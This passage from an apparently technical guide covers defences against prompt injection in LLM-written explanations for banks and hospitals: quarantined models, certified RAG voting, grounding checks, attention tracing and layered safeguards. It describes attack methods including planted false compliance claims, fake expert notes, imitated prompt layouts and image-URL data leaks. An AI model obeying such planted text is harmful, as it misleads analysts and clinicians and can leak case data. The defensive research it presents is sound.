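Templates suit explanations of statistical models best, because the input already has a regular form. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to turn lists of features into prose. Each entry gives a feature's name, its value and how much it changed the prediction. For a house-price model, one entry lists a living area of 2,090 square feet and a contribution of 16,382.07 dollars. GPT-4o writes that this area raises the predicted price by about 16,400 dollars. A template with three slots could convey the same information. GPT-4o contributes style, which it copies from three to five sample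 texts the user supplies.

Explingo also uses a second model to grade the text, and if the grade is too low, the system can show the standard chart of feature contributions instead. The second model may make mistakes, but the chart contains no generated prose. A bank could similarly fall back on a filled template, so that the analyst still gets an explanation when the model refuses or its text is rejected.

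The guarantee depends on what the slots accept. In a slot for the payment reference, the account holder's sentence would appear in the bank's own layout. If the analyst needs the wording, the code should print it as a quotation, with the writer's name beside it. If a language model reads the records and chooses the template, injected text can also make it choose the wrong one, as tests on security logs have found.

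### A quarantined model that returns typed values

Some untrusted text contains information that code cannot extract by itself. In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model reads untrusted text and another, which never receives that text, does the sensitive work. For an explanation, the steps are:

1. A quarantined model reads one untrusted field and answers a fixed question, such as which of the eight categories a payment reference belongs to.
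2. Code accepts the answer only if it has the right type: a date, a number within a range, yes or no, or a word from a list.
3. The writing model receives the verdict, the figures and these values, but none of the original text.
4. Code prints the verdict and the figures.

An injected instruction may take over the quarantined model completely. The worst it can then produce is a wrong value of an allowed type.

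This restriction also makes exhaustive testing conceivable. Suppose the bank tells the writing model only how many of the 14 payment references fall into each of the eight categories. The number of possible sets of counts is

C(14 + 8 − 1, 8 − 1) = C(21, 7) = 116,280

With the other figures fixed, a builder could generate an explanation for each of these in about 32 hours, at one per second, and then check them all. If the software always returns the same text for the same input, this test covers everything the account holder could achieve through the references in that case, but free text cannot be tested exhaustively in this way.

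The types protect the writing model only if none of them allows arbitrary text, and they don't ensure that the values are true. If the question is whether the text reports a compliance clearance, a false reference to one produces the answer "yes", which the writing model may report as fact. The builder should therefore take the facts that determine the conclusion from a trusted database and use the quarantined model only for details that could be wrong without much harm.

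CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, extends the pattern to assistants that can act. One model writes a small program from the user's request before the system opens any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks actions that break a security policy. A quarantined model extracts values as the program runs. An explanation system does the same job every time, so the bank's developers can write the program by hand. CaMeL's policies govern actions and the movement of data, so a summary can contain a false sentence without violating any of them, and the developers cannot rely on them to keep the text accurate.

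*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., also from 2025) includes the dual-model pattern among its six. All six follow the principle that a model that has read untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In an explanation system, the nearest equivalent to such an action is the sentence the analyst acts on.

The extra model calls add time and expense, but the loss of detail is a bigger drawback. For a clinic's letter, a hospital could use typed values for medication doses and test results, and link to the letter for other details.

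### When no rule gives the conclusion

When a model summarises a patient's history, code has no verdict from which to compute the right conclusion. Huang and Deng claim that in such cases no defence on the output can keep the flip rate below one. Their proof shows only that if a defence has just the verdict and the finished text, and the verdict does not determine the answer, the defence cannot be right every time against an attacker who fully controls the text. A check could still catch most flips, and real attackers seldom have full control. An output defence can also withhold the text and show something else, as Explingo does. The proof doesn't cover defences that use information beyond the verdict and the text.

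Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, provide an example. Their method, RobustRAG, can guarantee correct answers to some questions without any verdict to compare them with. It isn't purely an output defence, because it also controls what each model call reads:

1. The program gives each record, or small group of records, to the model separately.
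2. The model answers the same question from each one.
3. Code combines the answers in a way that limits the weight of any single answer.

With a fixed set of possible answers, the code can take a vote. Suppose five records vote 4 to 1 and an attacker can change one of them. The worst result is 3 to 2, so the answer stands. In general, if the winning answer has *w* votes and the runner-up has *r*, changing *m* votes cannot alter the result as long as

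*w* − *r* > 2*m*

because each change can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Here 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than 2 but less than 4, so the result survives one changed vote but not necessarily two. The rule also works in reverse. An operator who sees a vote of 4 to 1 and is sure that at most one record is corrupt knows that the same answer would have won without the attack. The answer may still be wrong if the honest records are.

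Free-text answers are harder to count because two correct answers may use different words. One of RobustRAG's methods extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, and the model writes the final answer using only those. With ten short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a word that appears only in the one planted answer never reaches the final prompt.

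To certify a question, the program works out which keywords an attacker could add or keep out. It generates an answer from every possible combination and records the worst score. Because scoring requires the correct answer, this procedure can evaluate the method on test questions but cannot certify new questions in live use.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten retrieved passages, one of them planted. The table covers two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are now several generations old:

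| Task | Result without an attack | Guaranteed result, whatever the planted passage contains |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 78–81% correct | 69–71% correct |
| Short answers | 53–71% correct | 26–38% correct |
| Biographies | 62–71 points out of 100 | 39–51 points out of 100 |

The guarantee weakens as the text gets longer, and explanations are most like the biographies. Another model scored the biographies, so the last row also depends on that model's judgement. RobustRAG did better than the guaranteed minimum against two actual attacks, which succeeded in 37 to 100 per cent of cases without the defence and in at most 15 per cent with it. It took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. The guarantee disappeared when half of the passages were corrupt.

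Voting is difficult to use for explanations mainly because it requires several independent records on the same point. The account holder in the bank case can write the same falsehood in all 14 payment references, which would pass a threshold of two. The operator should therefore give each writer, rather than each record, one vote. Voting also suppresses facts that appear only once. If one of ten letters mentions a patient's allergy, a threshold of two removes it from the summary even when there is no attack. Voting makes more sense for establishing what happened when several separate systems have logged the same event.

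### Successors to RobustRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the original text. The model answers from each record separately, and a second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. Code then selects the largest set of records whose answers do not contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of more reliable sources. The writing model receives those records in full.

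This improved long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, biographies scored 80.1 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81 for an undefended system. When the last document contained an injected instruction, the scores were 79 with this method, 61.4 with RobustRAG and 9.8 with no defense.

The guarantee also requires that an attacker corrupt at most a fifth of the records and that the comparing model rarely err. If two of ten records are corrupt, the model must wrongly report a contradiction between two harmless answers less than about 6 per cent of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91 per cent of the time on a standard test and 70 per cent on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure a slightly different task, but the results do not show that the model meets this condition. The theorem also applies only when there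 are enough records.

ReliabilityRAG would probably keep the false payment reference, because it removes records that contradict the majority and no other record in the bank's original prompt mentions compliance. Shen and colleagues assume that malicious documents will contradict the honest ones, since the attacker wants an answer that differs from what the honest documents support. But an account holder can instead add a claim about something those documents don't cover.

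Two methods from 2026 compare records through the numerical representations that models compute from them. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms small groups of retrieved passages and searches for a group close to more than half of the others. Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1 per cent and an accuracy of 71 per cent on one collection with a fifth of the passages planted. The method requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted text. Ten passages in groups of two make 45 groups, of which 28 are clean if two passages are planted, which is enough, but only 21 if three are. The certificate limits how far planted passages can shift the combined representation, but a small shift does not guarantee a correct answer. Tan and colleagues also aim the method at false passages rather than injected instructions.

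In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and discard the outliers. They prove that this removes every planted document if planted documents are in the minority and their representations differ clearly enough from those of harmless documents. They do not claim that every false document will differ this much. RAGSentinel also passes on no more than half of the retrieved documents, rounded up. That may be enough to answer a factual question, but an explanation that has to cover 14 transfers and three alerts can't leave out half of its evidence.

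### The bank example redesigned

The bank can combine enforcement, slots and typed values. Its new explanation has these parts:

| Part of the explanation | Who or what produces it | What the payment reference can change |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold. Score 0.91, threshold 0.80." | Code, from the fraud model and the rule | Nothing |
| "14 transfers in 24 hours, 9,420 euros in total." | Code, from the payment system | Nothing |
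| "Three earlier alerts." | Code, from the monitoring system | Nothing, because the code does not copy the alerts' text |
| "Compliance clearance on record: none." | Code, from the compliance database | Nothing |
| "References by category: 9 rent, 5 other." | A quarantined model, with code that checks the categories | The counts |
| A paragraph connecting these facts | The writing model, from the lines above | The wording, but only through the counts |
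| A link to the original references | Code, with the label "written by the account holder" | The whole text behind the link |

The claim about compliance can no longer enter the bank's own statements, and the analyst can read that no clearance exists. The system also needs to link to the analyst's note instead of including it in the prompt, because the note may repeat the customer's words.

The "Nothing" entry in the table depends on the fraud model not using the references. If the model takes their wording as input, the account holder may be able to lower the score, and enforcement will then print the verdict based on that lower score.

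The account holder can still influence the categories, for instance by typing "rent" into every reference, and the connecting paragraph might then describe the activity more mildly. The bank can word the line as "described by the account holder as rent" or leave out the categories. If it also leaves out the connecting paragraph, the reference can influence the analyst only as a quotation with its writer's name beside it.

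## Checking the finished explanation against the records

A bank can let the language model write the whole explanation and still test the text before the analyst sees it. The usual test is a grounding check, which determines whether the records support each statement. It catches some of the model's ordinary mistakes and some errors that an attacker caused. Its main weakness is that the attacker may have written some of the records.

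### From a paragraph to a list of statements

A program can run the check in five steps:

1. It splits the explanation into statements that each make one claim.
2. It links each statement to the fields that should support it.
3. Code compares the numbers, dates, names and directions in the statement with those fields.
4. A second language model judges whatever code can't compare.
5. If any statement fails, the program discards the text and shows a filled template.

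The writing model can help with the first two steps by returning a list of sentences, each with the identifiers of the fields it relies on. Code then rejects any sentence without a valid identifier. This check isn't enough by itself, because the model may cite a field that doesn't support the sentence.

The comparison in step 3 needs some tolerance, so that "about 9,400 euros" matches 9,420. Code also has to check the whole text against a list of required facts, such as the three earlier alerts, because checking one sentence at a time can't reveal an omission.

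In step 4, the second model should receive only one statement and its linked fields, and answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed". The program treats any answer except "supported" as a failure.

The fallback in step 5 should follow the first failure. Suppose an injected instruction corrupts 90 per cent of the texts that the model writes about one account, and the check passes 10 per cent of the corrupted texts and 95 per cent of the sound ones. With an immediate fallback, the analyst sees a corrupted text in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of cases. If the model instead tries again until a text passes, and the attempts are independent, the share is

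0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 49 per cent

because each retry gives the attack another chance.

### Errors that nobody planted

Finance papers from 2026 show why these checks are useful even without an attacker. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, to explain credit decisions. A statistical model predicted the risk of default, and two standard methods estimated how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. The prompt to phi-2 listed the features with the largest effects and the direction of each effect.

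In the audited case, an applicant with an income of 92,000 dollars asked to borrow the same amount, and the predicted risk was 94 per cent. The narrative attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, although the estimates showed that all three lowered it. It omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect.

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that code can run:

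- Membership: every feature in the text is among the main factors supplied to the model.
- Direction: the text gives each feature's effect the right sign.
- Coverage: the text mentions the strongest factor.

The narrative failed all three checks. Pratama and Tseng recommend showing a fixed template in such cases, and note that one audited failure is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

The estimates behind the checks are uncertain too. Over the whole sample, one method's top-ranked feature came eleventh in the other's ranking, so a coverage check may require different sentences depending on the method. A text can also pass all three checks and still mislead. The lender's loan grade already reflected earlier defaults, so the statistical model gave the defaults themselves almost no weight, and a narrative faithful to the model would leave them out.

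*SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026) describes a system for suspicious-activity reports that is meant to suppress any statement not supported by a sufficiently large attribution value. For example, a statement about a transaction needs support from a feature in the top 30 per cent by influence. In a test on a synthetic network of banks, only 60 per cent of statements met the requirement, and 57.7 per cent of values such as amounts, institutions and dates matched the data.

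The 60 per cent is the average of 30, 50 and 100 per cent for three kinds of evidence. Uddin concedes that the threshold almost guarantees the 100 per cent. The 30 per cent probably also comes from the threshold, since 30 per cent of features are always in the top 30 per cent. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well the sentences match their evidence. The system puts its thresholds in the writing model's prompt, but the model may not follow them. Code that deletes failing statements afterwards would enforce them.

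In *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a monitoring system for instant payments, the error came from a template. The system explains an alert by describing a change that would have brought the score below the threshold, either removing particular payments or changing a summary figure that identifies no payment. The system used the same template for both, so one draft for a regulatory filing stated that the alert rested on "0 related payment(s)".

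A numerical check would have passed that sentence because zero was the correct number. Abolfadl added separate wording for summary figures to state that they do not identify a transaction. A bank that falls back on templates needs a similar rule, so that code never prints a sentence citing evidence when the evidence list is empty.

### A claim that supports itself

None of these papers tested an attack, but parts of their checks also apply to injection. When code compares a number or a direction with a trusted value, the result is the same whether the model made a mistake or obeyed an injected instruction. If planted text makes the model omit the three alerts, checking against the list of required facts reveals the omission. The second model is less dependable under attack because it reads the linked fields, and an instruction there may change its answer.

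An attacker can also aim for statements that the check accepts. Suppose the explanation states that compliance has cleared the account. The program searches the records for support, finds the false payment reference and passes the statement. The explanation may even cite the reference as its source. In general, such a check accepts a statement *s* if

some record in *R* supports *s*

where *R* contains all the retrieved records. Anyone who can write one record in *R* can make this true for any *s*. The check should use a smaller set, *T*, which contains only fields that outsiders cannot write.

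The table applies both versions to an invented explanation of the bank's hold:

| Statement in the explanation | Evidence from all records | Evidence from trusted fields only |
|---|---|---|
| "The score of 0.91 is above the threshold of 0.80." | Pass | Pass |
| "The account made 14 transfers in 24 hours." | Pass | Pass |
| "Compliance has cleared the account." | Pass, because the payment reference supports it | Fail, because the compliance database has no clearance |
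| "The payments are rent." | Pass, if the references mention rent | Fail, because only the references support it |
| No mention of the three alerts | Fail, because a required fact is missing | Fail, because a required fact is missing |

The stricter version uses the origin labels that the program attached to the records when it fetched them. Untrusted text may still support an attributed statement, such as "the account holder's reference claims a clearance".

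The bank should print "no clearance on record" only if the database search ran successfully and found nothing. If the query failed, the explanation should say that the program could not check. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026), a design for summarising patient records that has not yet been evaluated, proposes separate labels for data that the program looked for and did not find, data that the source cannot provide, failed queries, and data that the program never requested.

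### Testing judgments against findings

In a patient's chart, one letter can contain a test result, a doctor's opinion and a planted sentence, so an operator can't always sort the evidence by field. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, sort it by the kind of sentence. Their defence runs after a medical system has given its first answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence as a finding or a judgment. Findings include symptoms, measurements and completed treatment. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions, along with any sentence that is mixed or unclear.
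2. A larger model determines whether any judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model tests each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to disregard who supposedly made the judgment.
4. The program deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

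In one example, the system correctly recommended preventive treatment for a newborn exposed to HIV until an injected note, attributed to a consensus of experts, recommended reassurance instead. The defence removed the note because the findings did not support it, and the system recommended treatment again.

The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams. Each of the eight attacks added a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two used orders, and six used persuasion, such as an invented study or a false specialist opinion. The attack success rate covers only the questions the model answered correctly without the attack, and is the share of those where it switched to the attacker's choice.

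Sakib and colleagues tested attacks on a single model and on two systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, in which several model-driven agents discuss a case. Discussion did not reliably make attacks less successful. With Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases against MDAgents and 52.2 per cent against the single model. All the agents read the same planted passage, so most of them could make the same mistake.

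The results for MDAgents with two underlying models were:

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.8-27B | Attack success, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Not applicable | 54.7% |
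| Judgments tested against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Without an attack, the new defence barely changed accuracy, which fell from 89.3 to 89.0 per cent with Qwen and from 81.4 to 81.2 per cent with Llama. Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel block the whole record when they raise an alarm, so some of their apparent successes are cases with no answer.

These results confirm that defences against orders do little against false claims. Prompt Guard 2 stopped both attacks that gave orders but did not change the success rates of the other six. PromptArmor flagged none of the persuasive texts in two further collections. The six persuasive attacks succeeded against MDAgents in about 48 per cent of cases on average, with both the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and Meta-SecAlign's version. Each average covers only the questions that the model answered correctly without an attack, so the two sets of questions differ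 somewhat.

The defence works because a model can often recognise a bad argument when examining it separately. In cases where an attack had succeeded, the same model rejected 84 to 89 per cent of the planted texts when asked to test them against the findings.

Without the labelling step, the checking model received the whole record as evidence, including the planted text, so a planted claim could support itself. In a test on 100 questions with Qwen, the false expert consensus then succeeded in 33 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent when the check used only findings.

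A simpler version, in which one call reads the full record and lists every unsupported sentence, also did badly. It made the system answer again on 88 per cent of 50 harder questions, compared with 40 per cent for the full method, because it also flagged sound advice and parts of the case description.

### Misses, lost advice and cost

When an attack had succeeded, the small model correctly labelled the planted text as a judgment 97 per cent of the time. The next step sent 96 per cent of those texts on for checking, and the check rejected 87 per cent of what it received. Together, the three steps catch about 81 per cent of successful attacks (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.87), and most of the misses happen at the check.

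Attackers who know the method do somewhat better. Sakib and colleagues designed one attack against each model-based step, for instance by presenting a recommendation as a finding. These attacks succeeded in 3 to 14 per cent of cases with the defence and 19 to 52 per cent without it. In another test, a language model rewrote the planted text up to five times after seeing the system's answers. These rewritten attacks succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent of cases with the defence and 54 to 84 per cent without it. An attacker with access to the checking models could search for better wording and might succeed more often.

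A bank may be less exposed to such rewriting, because account holders don't normally see the explanations. They still get some feedback from seeing whether the bank releases the money.

The defence also discards good advice. When Sakib and colleagues added a true expert note to the MedQA questions, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89 to 98 per cent, but the defence reduced it to 93. On the hardest collection, the true notes raised accuracy from 37 to 83 per cent and the defence reduced it to 52. The check keeps a judgment only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to remove advice on the questions the model cannot answer well without it. For a hospital, flagging an unconfirmed opinion and naming its author may be safer than deleting it.

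Multiple-choice answers are also easier to protect than prose. When MDAgents with Qwen wrote free-text recommendations from retrieved documents, the defence reduced the share that a judging model rated harmful from 26.5 to 14.1 per cent. Writing explanations is more like this task than like answering multiple-choice questions.

The checks cost about two dollars per 1,000 records. They call the small model once per sentence, so real charts would cost more because they are much longer than exam questions.

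### When the attacker forges a finding

Sakib and colleagues take the findings as given. If an attacker can plant a false laboratory value, that value becomes evidence, and a wrong recommendation may pass because it agrees with that value. They leave this problem to checks at the source of the data. For example, a hospital could accept test results only from the laboratory's own system and treat a result quoted in a letter as the letter writer's claim.

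The false payment reference in the bank example is closer to a forged finding than to a bad judgment. The small model is instructed to count completed events as findings, and a compliance clearance is a completed event. A bank that copied the medical design unchanged might therefore accept the reference as evidence. Sorting text by who wrote it avoids this mistake, because the account holder wrote the reference, whether it is classed as a finding or a judgment.

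Hospitals can combine the two methods by counting a sentence as evidence only if it is a finding and comes from a trusted source. This would also exclude many honest findings, such as symptoms that only the patient can report. The explanation can still include them with attribution, as in "the patient reports chest pain".

### Links and active markup

An explanation can cause harm even if every statement in it is true. Many programs display a model's output as formatted text. If the program also loads images from web addresses in that text, the analyst's browser contacts those addresses as soon as the explanation opens. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that contains case data, such as an account number, opening the explanation may leak that data, even if the model has no tools.

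Code can prevent this by displaying the model's output as plain text. If the bank wants some formatting, it should allow a few harmless elements, such as paragraphs and lists, and remove everything else. Searching for dangerous markup is less reliable because the attacker needs only one form that the search misses. The bank can also configure the analyst's browser to block images and scripts from other servers.

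The analyst still needs links to the records. Code can create them from the field identifiers, so the model never has to write a web address. The program should also remove any web address, telephone number or email address that does not come from a trusted field and leave a visible note in its place, because an analyst could otherwise copy it from the plain text. Like enforcement of the verdict, these measures work whatever the model writes, as long as the code is correct.

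### The analyst as a check

Many operators rely on the person who reads the explanation to catch what the program misses, but that person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error, following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system did not flag. An analyst could therefore accept a false clearance or miss alerts that the explanation left out.

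Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. But when the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

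The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources, so doctors already inclined to believe the answer may have rated them more favourably. Nobody had planted any text either, but an injected claim could produce the same dangerous combination of a wrong statement and a source that seems to support it. An analyst who follows the citation to the payment reference will find the words the explanation led them to expect.

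*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more common but appeared to make the errors larger. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. On the same basis, the figure in the study by Chanda and colleagues is 17 of 736, or about 2 per cent. An attacker chooses the case in which the explanation will be wrong, so the bank should worry more about how often analysts accept a wrong explanation than about the average over all cases.

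Adding more explanation may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the advice is easier than doing the task alone. It also cites evidence for having people decide before they see the advice.

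A bank could apply both findings by first showing the analyst the figures and alerts that code prints. The analyst would enter a provisional decision before seeing the model's paragraph, which would show the writer's name beside every quotation. An analyst who then changed the decision would have to enter which trusted field justifies the change. This takes time, so the bank might reserve it for large sums or for explanations that quote untrusted text. None of these studies tested such a procedure against planted text.

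### Tracing a bad explanation to its record

When an analyst or a check finds a false statement, the bank needs to know which record caused it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for this record using attention weights. An attention weight indicates how much one token contributes to a language model's processing of another. The method feeds the prompt and the finished text back into a model and scores each record by the weights its tokens receive when the model processes the finished text.

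A simple average over all the tokens in a record works poorly, because most of the useful signal is in a few of them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens with the highest weights. Repeated claims cause another problem, since they divide the attention between them. To reduce this effect, the program draws 30 random samples, each containing 40 per cent of the records. The score of record *t* is

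(1/30) × Σ *e*(*b*, *t*)

where the sum covers the samples *b* that contain *t*, and *e*(*b*, *t*) is the average weight of its top five tokens in that sample. The program then reports the highest-scoring records.

One test used a prompt with 50 retrieved passages, five of which were false and planted. On average, 95 per cent of the five passages AttnTrace reported were planted, compared with 80 per cent for TracLLM, the best earlier method. AttnTrace took about 8 seconds per explanation, and TracLLM took 135. When the planted text was instructions injected into long documents, 96 to 99 per cent of the passages AttnTrace reported contained it, and tracing took 19 to 44 seconds.

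Removing the reported passages also stopped most attacks. In a basic test with injected instructions, it cut the attack success rate from 77 to 1 per cent. The method works for commercial models whose attention weights are secret, because a small open model can stand in for them. With Llama-3.1-8B as the stand-in, AttnTrace found 97 per cent of the false passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers in one collection.

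Wang, Geng and colleagues tried to evade AttnTrace by optimising planted text to steer the model while attracting little attention, but AttnTrace found the text every time. When they split an instruction into four parts across a document, the five passages AttnTrace reported included 77 to 87 per cent of the parts. Reporting ten passages raised this to between 88 and 98 per cent, but more than half of those passages were harmless.

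AttnTrace is for use after someone has noticed a bad explanation. It always reports the most influential records, even when they are harmless, so a high score doesn't prove an attack. It can, however, narrow down what a detector has to check. In one test, the detector DataSentinel flagged every harmless long document, but only 6 per cent of them when it examined just the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. Used this way, it missed up to 21 per cent of the attacks.

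For the bank's short prompt, the program should remove all the text by one writer together and generate the explanation again, which is possible if it has kept the origin labels. Removing one record at a time is not enough if the account holder has put the same false claim in all 14 payment references, because removing one of them changes little.

To trace an explanation weeks later, the bank must also have saved the exact prompt and the text the analyst saw. Abolfadl's system records each decision and explanation in a log where every entry depends on the previous one, so later changes to an entry are visible. Once the bank has identified the false reference, it can search for the same claim in other records and recheck the explanations that used those records.

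## What several layers together achieve and cannot guarantee

Every layer misses some attacks, so operators combine several. The bank might screen records with a detector, use a writing model trained to ignore orders in data, and run a grounding check on the finished text. It is tempting to multiply their miss rates. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

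0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

But the attacks that pass the detector are not a random sample. They may be unusually well disguised, in which case the other layers will do worse on them than on attacks in general. Suppose the writing model obeys 60 per cent of the instructions that the detector missed, and the grounding check passes 70 per cent of the resulting explanations. Then the share is

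0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042, or 4.2 per cent

which is 42 times as much. Separate tests could not tell these two cases apart, because each layer might still miss 10 per cent of all attacks when tested alone.

The gap matters more when the attacker can keep trying. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent, or 1 − (1 − 0.042)⁵⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

An account holder can easily make 50 small transfers. Repeating the same injected sentence in all 50 would help an attacker less than this calculation suggests, but rewording it after each failure could help more.

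False alarms also accumulate. If any layer can hold back an explanation, three layers that each wrongly reject 2 per cent of sound explanations will together reject up to 6 per cent.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same inputs and have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

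Multiplying the miss rates of two layers gives the share of attacks that both miss only if their misses are uncorrelated. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5 per cent of attacks get past both, instead of the 1 per cent that multiplying gives.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different layers miss the same harmful actions. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent with tools might attempt, such as deleting a database. The layers were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions, and 5.2 per cent got past both. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 per cent would have. The text patterns alone missed 13.4 per cent, and 1.3 per cent got past both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4 per cent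 expected if their misses were independent.

Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would have produced it:

*n* = ln P(all miss) / ln *g*

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Counting referrals to a human as misses, two judges from the same supplier were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and the patterns plus one judge 1.86 to 2.09. Adding a judge from another supplier helped little. In a further test on part of the data, such pairs were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. A bank that buys its detector and its checking model from different companies should therefore not assume that their mistakes are unrelated.

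The pattern layer, which is ordinary code, made different mistakes from the models, but it does not work well everywhere. It missed 53 per cent on cloud and infrastructure actions, which its patterns did not cover. Lowering one layer's miss rate also does not always improve the combination. An extra set of patterns cut the pattern layer's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that any three of the judges had let through.

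Layers can miss the same attacks because they share a base model's weaknesses or learned from the same training examples. Some attacks are also harder for every layer to detect. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to break its safety rules. In their study, the difficulty of each forbidden request explained 71 per cent of the correlation among most pairs of safeguards. For Yang's judges, difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

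An attacker can also write a single text that passes every layer. The false payment reference could do this without special effort from the attacker, because it contains no instruction for the first two layers to catch, and a grounding check that treats every record as reliable would accept it as evidence.

More layers do not necessarily give more protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards on an old open model, Vicuna-7B. One of them, a model that classifies requests and answers, cut attack success from 74 to 3 per cent by itself, while five of the other six had no measurable effect. Adding up the results from individual safeguards predicted that the whole stack would refuse 60 per cent of harmless test requests, but it refused 83 per cent.

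### Security logs in 48 conditions

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, ran the test closest to an explanation system. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, classify log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. For each task they generated 200 artificial entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing. They added planted text to one field of each malicious entry, always a field that an outsider could have written. The text took one of four forms:

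- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, as if from a security administrator
- an imitation of the prompt's layout, with a fake end of the log and a fake verdict
- an order disguised as encoded text

The experiment covered every combination of attack and task in four defence settings, for a total of 48 conditions. The plain setting simply joined the fields together. The structured setting put tags around the fields and warned the model that their contents were untrusted. The scrubbed setting added a keyword filter to the structured prompt. The restricted setting limited the output to fixed labels or prepared sentences but used the structured prompt without the filter, so no setting combined all the defences.

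An attack on classification succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. An attack on recommendations succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it followed the planted instruction, omitted the attack or ended with a false judgment of "benign".

| Setting | Average over all attacks and tasks | False authority, classification | False authority, summary | Imitated layout, summary | Best attack, recommendation |
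|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.6% | 68% | 49% | 96% | 39% |
| Structured | 17.3% | 15% | 44% | 75% | 37% |
| Scrubbed | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% |
| Restricted | 11.8% | 33% | 24% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang conclude that each layer helps from falling average success rates, but these include two attacks that rarely worked. The disguised order never succeeded, and the direct order succeeded in at most 15 per cent of cases in any condition. For the other two attacks, the average success rate fell from 50.5 per cent in the plain setting to 33.2 and 22.5, then rose to 23.5 in the restricted setting, so the final improvement in the overall average came entirely from direct orders. An attacker will choose an attack that works, and the best one against summaries succeeded in 96, 75, 35 and 38 per cent of cases across the four settings.

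Restricting the output made one attack, a false claim of administrator authority, more successful. The attack led the model to classify 15 per cent of malicious entries as benign with the structured prompt alone, and 33 per cent when the output was also restricted. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the model has already read the claim by the time an output limit applies. They argue that, with fewer possible answers, the model's deference to the supposed administrator leads it to answer "benign" more often.

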